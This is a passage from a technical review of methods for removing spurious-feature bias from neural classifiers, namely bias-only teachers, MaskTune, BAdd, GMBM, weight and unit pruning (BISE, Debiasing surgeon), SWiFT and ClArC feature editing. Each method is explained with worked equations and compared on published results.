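Another way to avoid the check is to make the bias predictor so restricted that we can assume it relies on bias. *Towards Debiasing DNN Models from Spurious Feature Influence* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a "bias-only teacher" made of two networks. The first learns to predict the protected attribute, such as gender, and outputs one number for each value of the attribute. The second predicts the class from those numbers alone. For a sentence about a woman who feels irritated, the second network must predict whether the emotion is anger or joy from just two numbers, one for "male" and one for "female".

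The classifier proper, called the student, trains on three losses while the teacher stays fixed:

L = L_CE + β₁ L_EX + β₂ L_IM

L_CE is the usual classification loss, and β₁ and β₂ are weights the researcher sets. L_EX penalises overlap between the student's explanation and the teacher's. An explanation is a list of numbers, one per word or table column, showing how much each input contributed to the score of the correct class. L_EX multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose the teacher's explanation gives "woman" 0.9 and "irritated" 0.1. A student that gives each word 0.5 has an overlap of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. If the student moves to 0.1 for "woman" and 0.9 for "irritated", the overlap falls to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

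Du and colleagues compute the explanations with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over 50 points between an all-zero input and the real one. This largely avoids the failure described earlier, in which a gradient is zero because the output has levelled off. They convert each word's contribution to a positive length, so the overlap can't fall below zero. Contributions from table columns can be negative, and the formula doesn't take their absolute value, so as written it would reward a student for using a sensitive column in the opposite direction to the teacher.

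L_IM works without explanations. It adds α times the logarithm of the teacher's probabilities to the logarithm of the student's, then scores the combined prediction. If the teacher already gets an example right from gender alone, the student gains less by learning the same thing. Du and colleagues derive the combination from Bayes' rule, assuming that the sensitive and task-relevant inputs are independent given the class and that the classes are about equally common. In early experiments with α = 1, the student began to discriminate against the previously privileged group, and the researchers settled on values from 0.001 to 0.06. Even at 0.06, a teacher that gives odds of 99 to 1 shifts the combined odds by a factor of only about 1.3.

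They tested the method on three tables of personal data and one set of synthetic sentences. The fullest figures come from MEPS, a medical dataset where the task is to predict heavy use of health care and race is the protected attribute:

| Training of the student | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Opportunity gap | Odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 0.857 | −0.195 | −0.243 |
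| Overlap loss only | 84.3% | 0.956 | −0.061 | −0.078 |
| Combined-prediction loss only | 86.0% | 0.938 | −0.037 | −0.063 |
| Both | 84.6% | 0.950 | −0.057 | −0.070 |

The parity ratio is the rate of favourable predictions in the unprivileged group divided by the rate in the privileged group, so 1 means equal rates. The opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates, and the odds gap adds the difference in false positive rates, so 0 is best for both. All three versions improved fairness. The loss that suppresses inputs directly reduced accuracy more than the combined-prediction loss did, and it did better only on the parity ratio. Using both losses gave lower accuracy and larger opportunity and odds gaps than using the combined-prediction loss alone.

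The teacher's first stage is a discriminator, so it is open to Kurmi and colleagues' objection. If most of the angry sentences are about women, "irritated" helps to predict "female". This hardly happened on the synthetic sentences. The teacher gave gendered words such as "sister" about 2,900 times as much importance as emotion words, because one gendered word is enough to identify the gender. The same ratio was 0.05 for the student, compared with 0.35 after ordinary training and 0.21 after adversarial training. Du and colleagues computed the ratio only for these sentences. In tabular data, where race has to be inferred from several columns, the teacher may rely more on features that are relevant to the task.

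Accuracy rose on the sentences but fell on the three tabular datasets. Du and colleagues had added the bias only to the training sentences, so ignoring it improved accuracy on the test set. In the tabular datasets, the sensitive inputs also predict the label in the test data, so a classifier that ignores them is less accurate.

Suppressing one attribute can also shift the bias to another. On MEPS, the student that had learned to rely less on race had a wider odds gap for gender, −0.095 compared with −0.076 after ordinary training. Adding a second teacher, for gender, narrowed the gap to −0.036 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The method can handle several biases if someone has identified and labelled each one.

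### Masking what the classifier itself relied on

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani et al., 2022) needs no bias labels because it treats the trained classifier as its own bias predictor. After ordinary training, it uses a variant of Grad-CAM to compute a heat map of every training image for the class the network predicted, whether or not that prediction was correct. It sets to zero every pixel whose heat value is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that image, then trains the same network for one more epoch on the masked images.

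A wrong mask does little harm because the second stage is short. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues use a small learning rate, having found that larger rates or more epochs made the network forget what it had learned. The aim is a classifier that uses both the old clue and a new one. The size of the mask also matters. Setting the threshold at the mean or one standard deviation above it removed a large part of the image, while setting it three standard deviations above removed very little.

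Checking the prediction would rarely make a difference here, because large networks usually end up classifying almost every training image correctly. But a network can be correct without using the shortcut. On a bias-conflicting image, it may have recognised the object itself, and MaskTune then hides the object. The harm is limited because such images are few.

The first test used handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In training, 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones had a small blue square in the top left corner. The biased test set reversed this, with a square on every high digit and none on the low ones. MaskTune scored 98.26% on it, while masking a randomly placed window up to half the image's width scored 59.06%. On digits without squares, MaskTune scored 98.46% and random masking 91.02%. The comparison shows that the heat map highlighted the square, which a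 random window seldom covers. This is an easy case for a heat map because the whole shortcut is in one corner, away from the digit.

On CelebA, where the task was to classify hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. The best competing method that also used no group labels, even to choose the final model, reached 55.0% worst-group accuracy. These are the original results, and independent groups have since re-tested the method.

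MaskTune's Waterbirds result depends on a cleaned dataset. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed pictures that contained both kinds of bird and corrected mislabeled species. They report that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training rose from the published 60% to 80.8% after these repairs. MaskTune added another 5.6 points, a smaller gain than the repairs gave, to reach 86.4%. A method trained with full group labels scored 89.3%.

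### When the first clue is not the shortcut

MaskTune assumes that networks learn the simplest usable clue first and that the shortcut is simpler than the class. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues prove that if training always returns the least complex model that fits the data, and the model still fits after masking, then the second model is at least as complex as the first. This doesn't show that the second model is less biased, since a more complex model can rely on a more complex shortcut.

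The MaskTune paper acknowledges that its method hides the first clues a network finds, "whether they are spurious or not". If a network recognises cows by their heads, masking the head should lead it to learn the texture of the hide as well, so that it can use both. The paper also tests the method on ImageNet, as a case where nobody knows of a shortcut, and overall accuracy fell from 78.86% to 78.21%. Some classes gained a lot, with accuracy rising from 44% to 82% on "crane" and from 48% to 64% on "coffeepot", but losses in other classes must have outweighed these gains, since the overall figure fell.

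In principle, masking could even teach a network to rely on the background. If the network already recognises animals by shape, the mask hides the animal, and the second stage trains the network on what is left. An experiment on nine groups of ImageNet classes gives some evidence against this. MaskTune raised accuracy from 75.6% to 78.6% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and from 85.6% to 88.1% on objects with no background. It lowered accuracy on the unaltered images by 0.7 points.

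When a dataset has two shortcuts, hiding the first can leave the second in place. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues put two coloured patches on the digits and repeated the cycle of masking and fine-tuning:

| Rounds of masking | Keeping earlier masks | Starting from the original image each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18.59% | 18.59% |
| 1 | 24.68% | 28.08% |
| 2 | 97.01% | 30.69% |
| 3 | 98.88% | 24.91% |

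The figures are accuracy on the biased test set, and the difference between the columns in round 1 is within the variation between runs. One round of masking barely helped. Two rounds worked, but only when the second mask was added to the first. When the second mask replaced the first, the earlier patch was visible again and the network could use it again.

This raises the problem of when to stop. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the masked training data, because no useful clues are left. But by then the masks may have covered the object along with the shortcuts. In their other experiments, the researchers used a single round to save time.

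Masking a region also works only if the shortcut occupies a region. *MaskTune* warns that its method may fail when a camera or medical scanner shifts all pixel values slightly. The difference between colour and greyscale in CIFAR-10S poses a similar problem because it covers the whole picture, including the animal. More broadly, *Let Samples Speak* (2025) argues that methods which filter features based on an assumption, such as that bias is simple, may do poorly on real data, where spurious correlations are intricate and hard to identify.

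Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also use the masked model when nobody can tell which clue is the right one. They multiply the probabilities that the original network and the fine-tuned one assign to a class, and the combined classifier gives no answer when the product is low. If cows always stood on grass in training, it would answer confidently only for a cow on grass. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images left unanswered, the error was 6.54%, compared with 6.98% for the best earlier method. This makes the classifier more cautious where the two clues conflict, but it doesn't remove the shortcut.

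### Adding the bias features during training

*BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse of masking. While the encoder learns, *BAdd* adds features b, which represent the bias, to the encoder's output h. The final layer receives h + b, so it can use the shortcut without the encoder having to learn it. After training, *BAdd* drops b and refits only the final layer on h.

The case starts with an explanation of why ordinary training gets stuck. A network that relies on colour has almost no loss on aligned images, so conflicting images dominate the next update and push the network away from colour. That raises the loss on the far more numerous aligned images, and the following updates push the network back towards colour.

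A calculation with 95 aligned and 5 conflicting photographs shows how adding b changes this. With two classes, the strength of an example's pull on the network's output is 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct class. Suppose the encoder has just stopped using colour, and the correct class gets a probability of 0.5 on every photograph. The aligned photographs pull with a total strength of 47.5 and the conflicting ones with 2.5, so the encoder soon starts using colour again. If b supplies the colour instead, the probability becomes 0.99 on aligned photographs and 0.01 on conflicting ones, and the totals become 0.95 and 4.95. The five conflicting photographs now account for 84% of the pull, and the encoder can reduce their loss only by learning about the animals. The combined-prediction loss of Du and colleagues applies the same idea to probabilities instead of features.

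BAdd has no mask condition, but errors in the bias features can still affect it. Suppose a discriminator supplies b and mistakes a colour image of a deer for greyscale because of the antlers. b then indicates "deer", so the network classifies the image correctly without help from the encoder, and one of the few informative examples loses its influence on training. Sarridis and colleagues offer the alternative of computing b directly from the true bias labels, which avoids this problem. They expect a trained predictor to capture more visual detail, but they used labels for a version of CIFAR-10 with texture as the bias, where a predictor was hard to train. With 95% skew, accuracy on that dataset rose from 39.4% to 59.5%.

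BAdd scored 91.7% on digits whose background colour matched the class 99.9% of the time, compared with 11.8% for ordinary training and 90.5% for the best competing method. Its lead over the best competing method was larger when the digit's colour and the background's colour each matched the class 99% of the time. BAdd then scored 69.5%, compared with 25.5% for ordinary training and 42.0% for the best competing method. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 92.9%, level with the best competing method.

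In the 2024 preprint of the same work, Sarridis and colleagues varied how and where the bias features enter. Attaching b to h as extra entries gave 36.5% on the digits with 99.9% skew, compared with 91.7% for adding it. The gap is surprising because a linear layer that receives the two separately can do everything addition allows, by using the same weights for both. The difference must therefore come from what training makes the encoder learn. Sarridis and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier that relies on the attached entries fails when colours are random, while ignoring them amounts to ordinary training.

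Adding b late also works best. With 99% skew, adding it after the last of four convolutional layers gave 98.1%, compared with 74.6% after the first. Adding b earlier leaves fewer layers that can stay free of the bias.

### Penalising gradients along the bias features

GMBM, a later method from Kurmi's group, extends this approach to several biases and adds a second stage. The first stage resembles BAdd, except that each bias feature gets its own weight for each image. Dwivedi and colleagues measure how closely each bias feature matches the image feature h in direction, then convert these similarities into positive weights that sum to 1. A bias that the encoder already reflects strongly therefore gets more weight in the sum that the classifier receives.

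The second stage takes the bias features away and applies the gradient penalty described earlier. The part of a bias feature b that is perpendicular to h is

l = b − (h·b / |h|²) h

and the penalty is 0.01 × (g·l)², where g is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to h. If h = (2, 0) and b = (1, 1), then l = (0, 1). A gradient of (−0.5, 0.4) gives g·l = 0.4 and a penalty of 0.0016. The penalty is zero when a small move along l would leave the loss unchanged, which is the sense in which the classifier ignores the bias.

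The penalty applies to every image, whether or not a bias predictor classified it correctly, but its strength varies. When the classifier is confident and correct, the gradient g is close to zero and so is the penalty, even if the confidence comes from a shortcut. The second stage therefore changes the classifier mostly through images that it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, which in a skewed dataset tend to be the bias-conflicting ones.

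The ablation of Dwivedi and colleagues covers digits with two colour biases, CelebA with gender as the class and lipstick as the bias, and COCO photographs with gender as the class and sports equipment as the bias:

| | Digits, 90% skew | Digits, 95% skew | Digits, 99% skew | CelebA, conflicting | COCO, conflicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 82.5% | 57.9% | 25.5% | 89.1% | 64.6% |
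| First stage only | 95.6% | 89.0% | 69.5% | 93.0% | 77.8% |
| Both stages | 96.1% | 91.5% | 74.6% | 94.5% | 83.9% |

The first stage brings most of the improvement, but the table's middle row needs caution. On all three datasets, its figures match those that Dwivedi and colleagues give for BAdd in the main paper. Either the two methods happened to score the same, or the row shows BAdd under another name. Dwivedi and colleagues also write that the second stage adds 2 points at 99% skew and halves a measure of bias amplification, but in the table it adds 5.1 points and leaves that measure unchanged.

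A separate experiment in the same supplement helps isolate the effect of the gradient penalty. Dwivedi and colleagues fine-tuned the first-stage network with other penalties. One setting had all penalty weights at zero, which amounts to plain fine-tuning, and it scored 95.98%, 91.28% and 70.67% at the three levels of skew. The gradient penalty adds 0.1, 0.2 and 3.9 points to those scores, so it seems to matter mainly when the skew is extreme.

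The two groups disagree about what adding bias features does to the encoder. Sarridis and colleagues made ten copies of each test digit with different background colours and compared their features. At 99.9% skew, the average similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.973 with BAdd and 0.416 with ordinary training. This suggests that the BAdd encoder's features depended little on colour. Dwivedi and colleagues grouped digits by colour and compared the groups' features. At 99% skew, the similarity was 0.67 with ordinary training, 0.67 after the first stage and 0.77 after the second. They conclude that the first stage mainly affects the final layer. That fits poorly with their theory that the first stage drives h to be perpendicular to the bias features. They state that the similarity between h and the bias features is near zero by the end of the first stage, but the averages they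 report over the course of training lie between 0.48 and 0.70.

*BiasFlow* (2026) distinguishes between robust predictions from one chosen final layer and the behaviour of new final layers trained on the same frozen encoder. Accuracy can be high in both cases. An encoder can already contain useful class features after ordinary training, and it can still encode the bias after the classifier has become more robust. Someone who reuses a debiased encoder for another task would need the stronger guarantee that new final layers will also be robust.

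It is also unclear whether GMBM or BAdd is more accurate on real photographs. On CelebA's conflicting images, with lipstick and makeup as the biases, Dwivedi and colleagues report 94.5% and 92.0% for GMBM, and 93.0% and 91.0% for BAdd. Sarridis and colleagues report 95.1% and 92.7% for BAdd, which is higher than both sets of figures. The studies used different test splits, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

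## The case for learning which weights or units to remove

A mask computed from one gradient depends on a single image and on how the bias predictor handled it. One can instead train the mask over the whole dataset until the network classifies well and relies less on the bias. Every image then gets the same mask, so the network needs no bias labels at test time and runs the same way as it did during mask training. With GBA, it is unclear whether either is true.

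Such a mask usually acts on weights, the numbers a network multiplies its activations by, or on whole units, the neurons or filters that each produce one output. Permanently setting some of these weights or units to zero is called pruning, and the remaining part of the network is a subnetwork.

### Less biased subnetworks inside biased networks

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* that networks that rely on a spurious correlation still contain subnetworks that do not. If so, ordinary training learns class features alongside the shortcut, and debiasing only has to disconnect the shortcut. But Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* that finding these subnetworks required many examples already known to be bias-conflicting, and a skewed dataset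 has few of them.

Park and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how the search can go wrong on skewed data. The label is +1 or −1. One input always equals the label, and each of several spurious inputs equals it with probability p. The trained weights stay fixed. The mask keeps the weight on the reliable input with probability π₀ and the weight on spurious input i with probability πᵢ. If αᵢ is the spurious weight divided by the reliable one, then

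training error ≤ 2 exp(−2(π₀ + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ)² / (1 + 4 Σ αᵢ²))

In unbiased test data, p is 0.5, so the term containing the spurious weights vanishes. Keeping those weights lowers the bound on the training error but leaves the bound on the test error unchanged. Optimising a mask on the training data therefore favours keeping them.

This compares two upper bounds and doesn't prove that the errors themselves differ. The test bound does not improve even if the mask removes every spurious weight, although a classifier that kept only the reliable weight would make no mistakes. The intuition still seems right to me as a point about the number of counterexamples, and it suggests adding examples in which every spurious input is wrong. If these make up a share φ of the data, 2p − 1 becomes 2p(1 − φ) − 1. With p = 0.95, the spurious inputs stop helping when φ reaches about 0.47.

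Park and colleagues tested this on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, in which each kind of object usually appears with one kind of image damage, such as blur. With 95% skew, the full network scored 45.66% on unbiased test images. A standard pruning method that removed 90% of the weights scored 44.21%, so pruning alone did not debias the network. Their method scored 60.24% at a similar size. It needs no bias labels because it treats the training images that a biased model misclassifies as bias-conflicting and emphasizes them while learning the mask.

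### Training gates on a frozen network

Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, start from a network that has had ordinary training and never change its weights. They learn the mask as follows:

1. They attach a discriminator to the encoder's output and train it to predict the bias label. Its own training does not affect the encoder.
2. They give each weight w a gate parameter m. If m is positive, the weight stays as it is. If m is negative, they multiply the weight by 2/(1 + e^(−m/τ)), where τ is a "temperature" that starts at 1.
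3. They adjust the gates to lower L + γI, where L is the classification loss, I is the mutual information between the discriminator's output and the bias labels, and γ sets the balance.
4. When performance on validation data stops improving, they halve τ and repeat, until every gate is in effect open or shut.

With m = −0.5, for example, the multiplier is 0.76 at τ = 1 and 0.01 at τ = 0.1. A second version uses one gate per unit instead of one per weight.

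Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0.71 bits for colour and animal in the horse and deer photographs, and zero for unrelated variables. Nahon and colleagues prefer it to a reversed gradient, which trains the encoder to make the discriminator wrong. A discriminator that labels every colour photograph "greyscale" and every greyscale one "colour" is always wrong, but its output still shows exactly which photographs are in colour. Lowering the mutual information makes the output less informative about colour.

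The test on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds gave these results, with 10% being chance for both digit and colour:

| Share of digits with the usual colour | Ordinary network | After pruning weights | After pruning units | Discriminator's accuracy after pruning weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 88.46% | 97.79% | 97.63% | 15.74% |
| 99.5% | 74.23% | 97.30% | 96.68% | 17.14% |
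| 99.7% | 46.04% | 89.36% | 92.46% | 27.84% |
| 99.9% | 10.02% | 22.29% | 19.91% | 23.13% |

In the first three rows, the frozen network clearly contained a good digit classifier. In the last row, pruning had little to extract, presumably because the network had been trained on too few conflicting digits to learn their shapes. Accuracy after pruning also depended on training time. At 99% skew, pruning after less than one epoch (one pass through the training data) gave chance accuracy. Pruning after ten epochs gave 46.39%, compared with 16.68% for the unpruned network.

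Nahon and colleagues obtained these results by learning the masks on balanced data, in which colour does not predict the digit. A discriminator trained on such data gains nothing from recognising the digit, so the problem that motivated GBA does not arise. But the balanced training split held about 36,000 digits, and anyone with that many could train an ordinary classifier on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that less biased subnetworks exist, but much weaker evidence that one can find them in practice.

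### Learning the mask from skewed data

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) try to learn the mask from the original skewed training set. The earlier method lowered accuracy on the coloured digits from 88.9% to 80.6% when they gave it skewed data. Their replacement, BISE, also keeps the weights frozen but uses one gate per unit, so the digit network has only 240 gates for its 531,210 weights. Removing whole units also makes the network faster on ordinary hardware.

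BISE first reweights the classification loss to emphasize rare combinations of class and bias attribute. With ten digits, ten colours and 99% skew, each aligned digit gets a weight of 0.101 and each conflicting digit a weight of 90. The conflicting digits then account for 90% of the total weight, as they would if digit and colour were unrelated.

De Moura Matos and colleagues also propose changing the penalty on mutual information so that it measures dependence on colour only in bias-conflicting examples. If the penalty covered the whole skewed dataset, it would penalise a classifier for naming the digits correctly, which is the objection Reimers and colleagues raised against unconditional independence.

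At 99% skew, digit and colour share about 3.2 of a possible 3.3 bits of information across the training set. Among conflicting digits, they share only 0.15 bits, because the colour is equally likely to be any of the other nine. A classifier can therefore get all of these digits right with almost no penalty.

The restriction doesn't work with two classes and two values of the bias attribute. Every conflicting horse is in greyscale and every conflicting deer is in colour, so the colour of these images can be predicted perfectly from the animal. A perfect classifier would therefore receive the full penalty, which the reweighted loss would have to outweigh.

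### Results with and without fine-tuning

BISE can stop once it has the mask, or it can fine-tune the surviving weights on the same skewed training set with the reweighted loss. The figures below are accuracy on unbiased test data, except for CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the network labels as toxic or not, where they are worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Pruned only | Pruned and fine-tuned | Best competing method |
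| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits, 99% skew | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Coloured digits, 99.7% skew | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 95% skew | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 51.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99.5% skew | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% | 30.0% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 76.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Digits with two background colours | 58.2% | 60.3% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
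| CivilComments | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.0% | 80.4% |

Pruning alone works well when the skew is moderate and there is only one shortcut. On CelebA it also cut the number of operations per image by more than half. When the skew is severe, pruning alone can fail completely, as it did on corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99.5% skew. On coloured digits at 99.9% skew, pruning raised accuracy only from 10.0% to 15.7%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 60.5%. No choice of weights to remove would have been enough there without also changing the values of the rest.

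The fine-tuned figures do not show how much the pruning contributed, because the reweighted loss is itself a debiasing method. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning the unpruned network with the same loss.

BISE also used an unbiased validation set to choose the best mask for the coloured digits, CelebA and CivilComments. De Moura Matos and colleagues found that taking the last mask instead made little difference on CelebA, where the pruned network scored 90.1% without fine-tuning, compared with 89.7% for the chosen mask. But on CivilComments, the pruned network's score fell from 80.4% to 67.9%.

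### What the discriminator contributes

An ablation on the coloured digits at 99% skew separates the two parts of the BISE loss:

| Loss used to learn the mask | Accuracy | Parameters removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain classification loss | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| Plain loss and mutual information | 91.1% | 18.7% |
| Reweighted loss | 96.0% | 18.5% |
| Reweighted loss and mutual information | 96.1% | 20.9% |

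Nearly all of the improvement comes from counting conflicting examples more heavily. The discriminator adds 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs, and mainly makes the network smaller. This weakens the case for using a bias predictor to identify what to remove, although one dataset with a simple shortcut isn't conclusive evidence.

The theory behind the discriminator also rests on a fragile assumption. BISE lowers the mutual information between the discriminator's output and the bias labels, which is meant to limit how much bias information the classifier can use. The supplement to *Bias In, Bias Out?* proves that this mutual information is an upper limit on the bias information the classifier can use if the discriminator predicts the bias perfectly, but says that this "cannot be always ensured". A weak discriminator could miss information that the classifier uses. Successful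 pruning also makes the bias harder to predict, which undermines the assumption.

De Moura Matos and colleagues checked the result by training new colour predictors on balanced data. The predictors were 97.6% accurate with the ordinary network's features and 82.1% accurate with the pruned network's. Colour was harder to predict from the pruned network's features, but they still contained a lot of information about it.

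BISE can run without bias labels. It instead uses the class predictions of a second network trained for one epoch, on the assumption that this network has learned only the shortcut by then. On CelebA, this version scored 87.5%, compared with 89.7% with true bias labels, though the 87.5% is the average of the three best runs.

### Soft masks on weight updates

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, argue that pruning often removes class information along with the bias. Their method keeps the weights and uses a mask to control how much each one changes during a short period of fine-tuning. The mask value for weight i is

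Mᵢ = |tanh(Norm(Bᵢ) / Norm(Pᵢ))|

Bᵢ is the weight's importance to bias, and Pᵢ is its importance to prediction. Each is the average squared gradient of a loss with respect to that weight. For Pᵢ, the loss is the classification loss. For Bᵢ, the loss measures how differently the network scores two groups of patients with the same diagnosis. Norm rescales the importances within each layer to range from 0 to 1, and tanh keeps the mask value below 1.

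SWiFT multiplies each weight's gradient by a mask value. A weight with a rescaled importance of 0.6 for bias and 0.2 for prediction has a bias-to-prediction ratio of 3 and a mask value of 0.995, so it changes at almost the normal rate. If the two importances are swapped, the mask value is 0.32 and the weight changes at about a third of the normal rate.

SWiFT fine-tunes the model in two steps. It first updates the encoder with the masked gradients, using a loss that mostly rewards equal treatment of the groups. It then zeroes the final-layer weights whose mask values are at or above that layer's average, and retrains the layer with more emphasis on accuracy.

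Yan and colleagues trained networks to detect melanoma in skin images and collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, then tested them on images from other collections. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The odds gap measures the difference in error rates between groups:

| Test collection and attribute | AUC before | AUC after | Odds gap before | Odds gap after |
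| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | 0.586 | 0.668 | 0.159 | 0.096 |
| DDI, skin tone | 0.601 | 0.625 | 0.113 | 0.064 |
| Atlas, gender | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| PAD-UFES-20, gender | 0.717 | 0.728 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| CheXpert, age | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| CheXpert, gender | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| NIH, age | 0.785 | 0.792 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
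| NIH, gender | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

Both measures improved in every row, which is unusual among the methods discussed so far. Several of the changes, however, are smaller than the variation between runs, and the skin-tone networks were still poor at detecting melanoma after debiasing. Two pruning methods did worse on AUC in most tests, and one lowered it from 0.788 to 0.691 on Atlas. Both pruning methods choose weights by importance scores instead of by training gates, so this comparison provides little evidence about BISE.

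Yan and colleagues also tested a mask with random values, a control that many masking papers lack. On Fitzpatrick-17k, it raised AUC to 0.615 and lowered the odds gap to 0.128. Fine-tuning with an arbitrary mask therefore accounts for about a third of the AUC gain and half of the fairness gain. The rest depends on which weights the mask favours. A version that either froze each weight or updated it fully reached only 0.622 AUC, so intermediate mask values seem to matter.

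The three main methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Bias labels | Data beyond the skewed training set | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nahon and colleagues | yes | balanced data for learning the mask | none |
| BISE | yes, or predictions from a biased model | in some tests, unbiased validation data for choosing the mask | optional |
| SWiFT | yes | a group-balanced set, up to a quarter the size of the training set | 10% of the original number of epochs |

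### When one unit carries both bias and class

Suppose a unit outputs 2 times the evidence for a mane plus 3 times the amount of green in the picture. A mask on that unit must keep both signals or remove both. Nahon and colleagues therefore doubt that masking the encoder's final outputs can work unless training has already separated bias from class. Removing individual weights is more flexible, because the mask can cut the connection that brings in green and keep the one that brings in the mane. This only helps if some earlier unit responds to green alone, since a connection from a unit that mixes the two signals carries both.

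Results on digits with two background colours show how much this can reduce accuracy. An ordinary network scored 100% when both colours matched the digit and 7.7% when neither did. After pruning with Nahon and colleagues' method, it scored between 34% and 40% on all four combinations of matching and conflicting colours. Pruning removed most of the dependence on colour but lowered average accuracy from 58.9% to 36.4%. BISE avoided that loss but left much of the bias in place, scoring 7.7% on digits where neither colour matched, up from 5.2%. Fine-tuning raised this to 13.7%.

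SWiFT can in principle retrain a weight that contributes to both classification and bias so that it contributes less to the bias. A weight that is equally important to both gets a mask value of tanh(1), or about 0.76, so it remains largely free to change, and only the classification loss preserves its class information. Yan and colleagues compute the mask once, before fine-tuning, because they assume each weight's role stays about the same over a few epochs.

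A pruning mask removes the same weights or units for every image. Nahon and colleagues show in a simplified model that removing the bias attribute lowers accuracy when the task depends on it. The same conflict can arise within one dataset. Green grass can cause the network to misclassify an animal in one image but help it make out an animal's shape in another, and a fixed mask cannot remove the green signal from only the first image.

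## The case for suppressing features only when an input calls for it

One can keep the network intact and decide at test time whether to suppress any features for each image, instead of removing the same weights for every image. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, argue for this with the example of horses and zebras. If many horses in the training photographs are jumping over striped hurdles, a network can learn to treat the hurdle as a sign of a horse, and its features for hurdles overlap with those for stripes. Suppressing stripes in every image to remove this shortcut makes zebras harder to recognise, because stripes are real evidence of a zebra.

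Bareeva and colleagues call this collateral damage and give two causes. A feature such as stripes can be spurious for one class and valid for another. The network can also encode the shortcut in features it uses for something unrelated.

### Resetting one direction in feature space

Their starting point is P-ClArC, an older method that edits the features of a trained network. It deals with artifacts, meaning bias attributes that an image either has or lacks, such as a hurdle, a watermark or a band-aid. P-ClArC represents the artifact as a direction v in feature space, which points from the features of images without the artifact to the features of images with it. If v has length 1 and an image has features a, the corrected features are

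h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

where z is the average of the features over clean images, the ones without the artifact. The term vᵀ(a − z) is a single number that measures how far the image lies beyond the clean average along v. Subtracting that amount gives every image the clean average in this direction and changes nothing at right angles to it.

Suppose feature 1 responds to hurdles, feature 2 responds to stripes, and the clean average is (1, 1). Because hurdles have stripes, the direction for hurdles is v = (0.8, 0.6):

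| Photograph | Features before | Distance beyond the clean average | Features after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse with a hurdle | (4, 2) | 3.0 | (1.6, 0.2) |
| Zebra, no hurdle | (1, 4) | 1.8 | (−0.44, 2.92) |

The horse loses most of its hurdle signal, as intended. The zebra has no hurdle to remove, but it loses more than a quarter of its stripe signal. Its hurdle feature also drops below zero, a value that the later layers may never have received in training.

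One way to find v is to train a linear classifier to detect the artifact and use its weights, but these can also be large for suppressor variables. A better way is to compute each feature's covariance with the artifact label. Bareeva and colleagues compared both directions with the actual change in a network's features when they added an artifact to an image. For a green box in pictures of birds, the cosine similarity with the actual change was 0.82 for the covariance method and 0.10 for the classifier weights. For light reflections in photographs of skin, the similarities were 0.62 and 0.34, so even the covariance direction was only approximate.

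Delzer and Bender (2026) add in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that all the images used to compute v should come from one class. Otherwise v mixes the artifact with features of the class, because the two are correlated.

P-ClArC leaves clean images unharmed only if they barely vary along v, but Bareeva and colleagues found that they do vary. In the bird network, clean birds of the species associated with the green box scored high in the direction of the box. In the skin network, pale skin and white patches, which could matter for a diagnosis, scored high in the direction of reflections.

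### Three conditions for a correction

The reactive version, R-ClArC, handles each image as follows:

1. The network classifies the image as usual.
2. A condition selects the artifacts to suppress in this image.
3. If it selects none, the original prediction stands. Otherwise, R-ClArC corrects the features for the selected artifacts and runs the remaining layers again.

Bareeva and colleagues tested two conditions for suppressing an artifact, separately and combined. The class condition is met when the network predicts a class for which the artifact is a known shortcut. The artifact condition is met when a separate linear classifier detects the artifact in the image's features.

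If the artifact is hurdles and the class is "horse", the class condition leaves an image unchanged whenever the network predicts "zebra", but it still alters clean photographs of horses. The artifact condition leaves those photographs unchanged, but a zebra's stripes might trigger the hurdle detector. Requiring both conditions leaves the most images unchanged, but a correction is missed whenever either condition fails. Bareeva and colleagues also propose finer conditions that they did not test, such as whether a heat map shows that the artifact influenced the prediction, or whether a human expert requests the correction.

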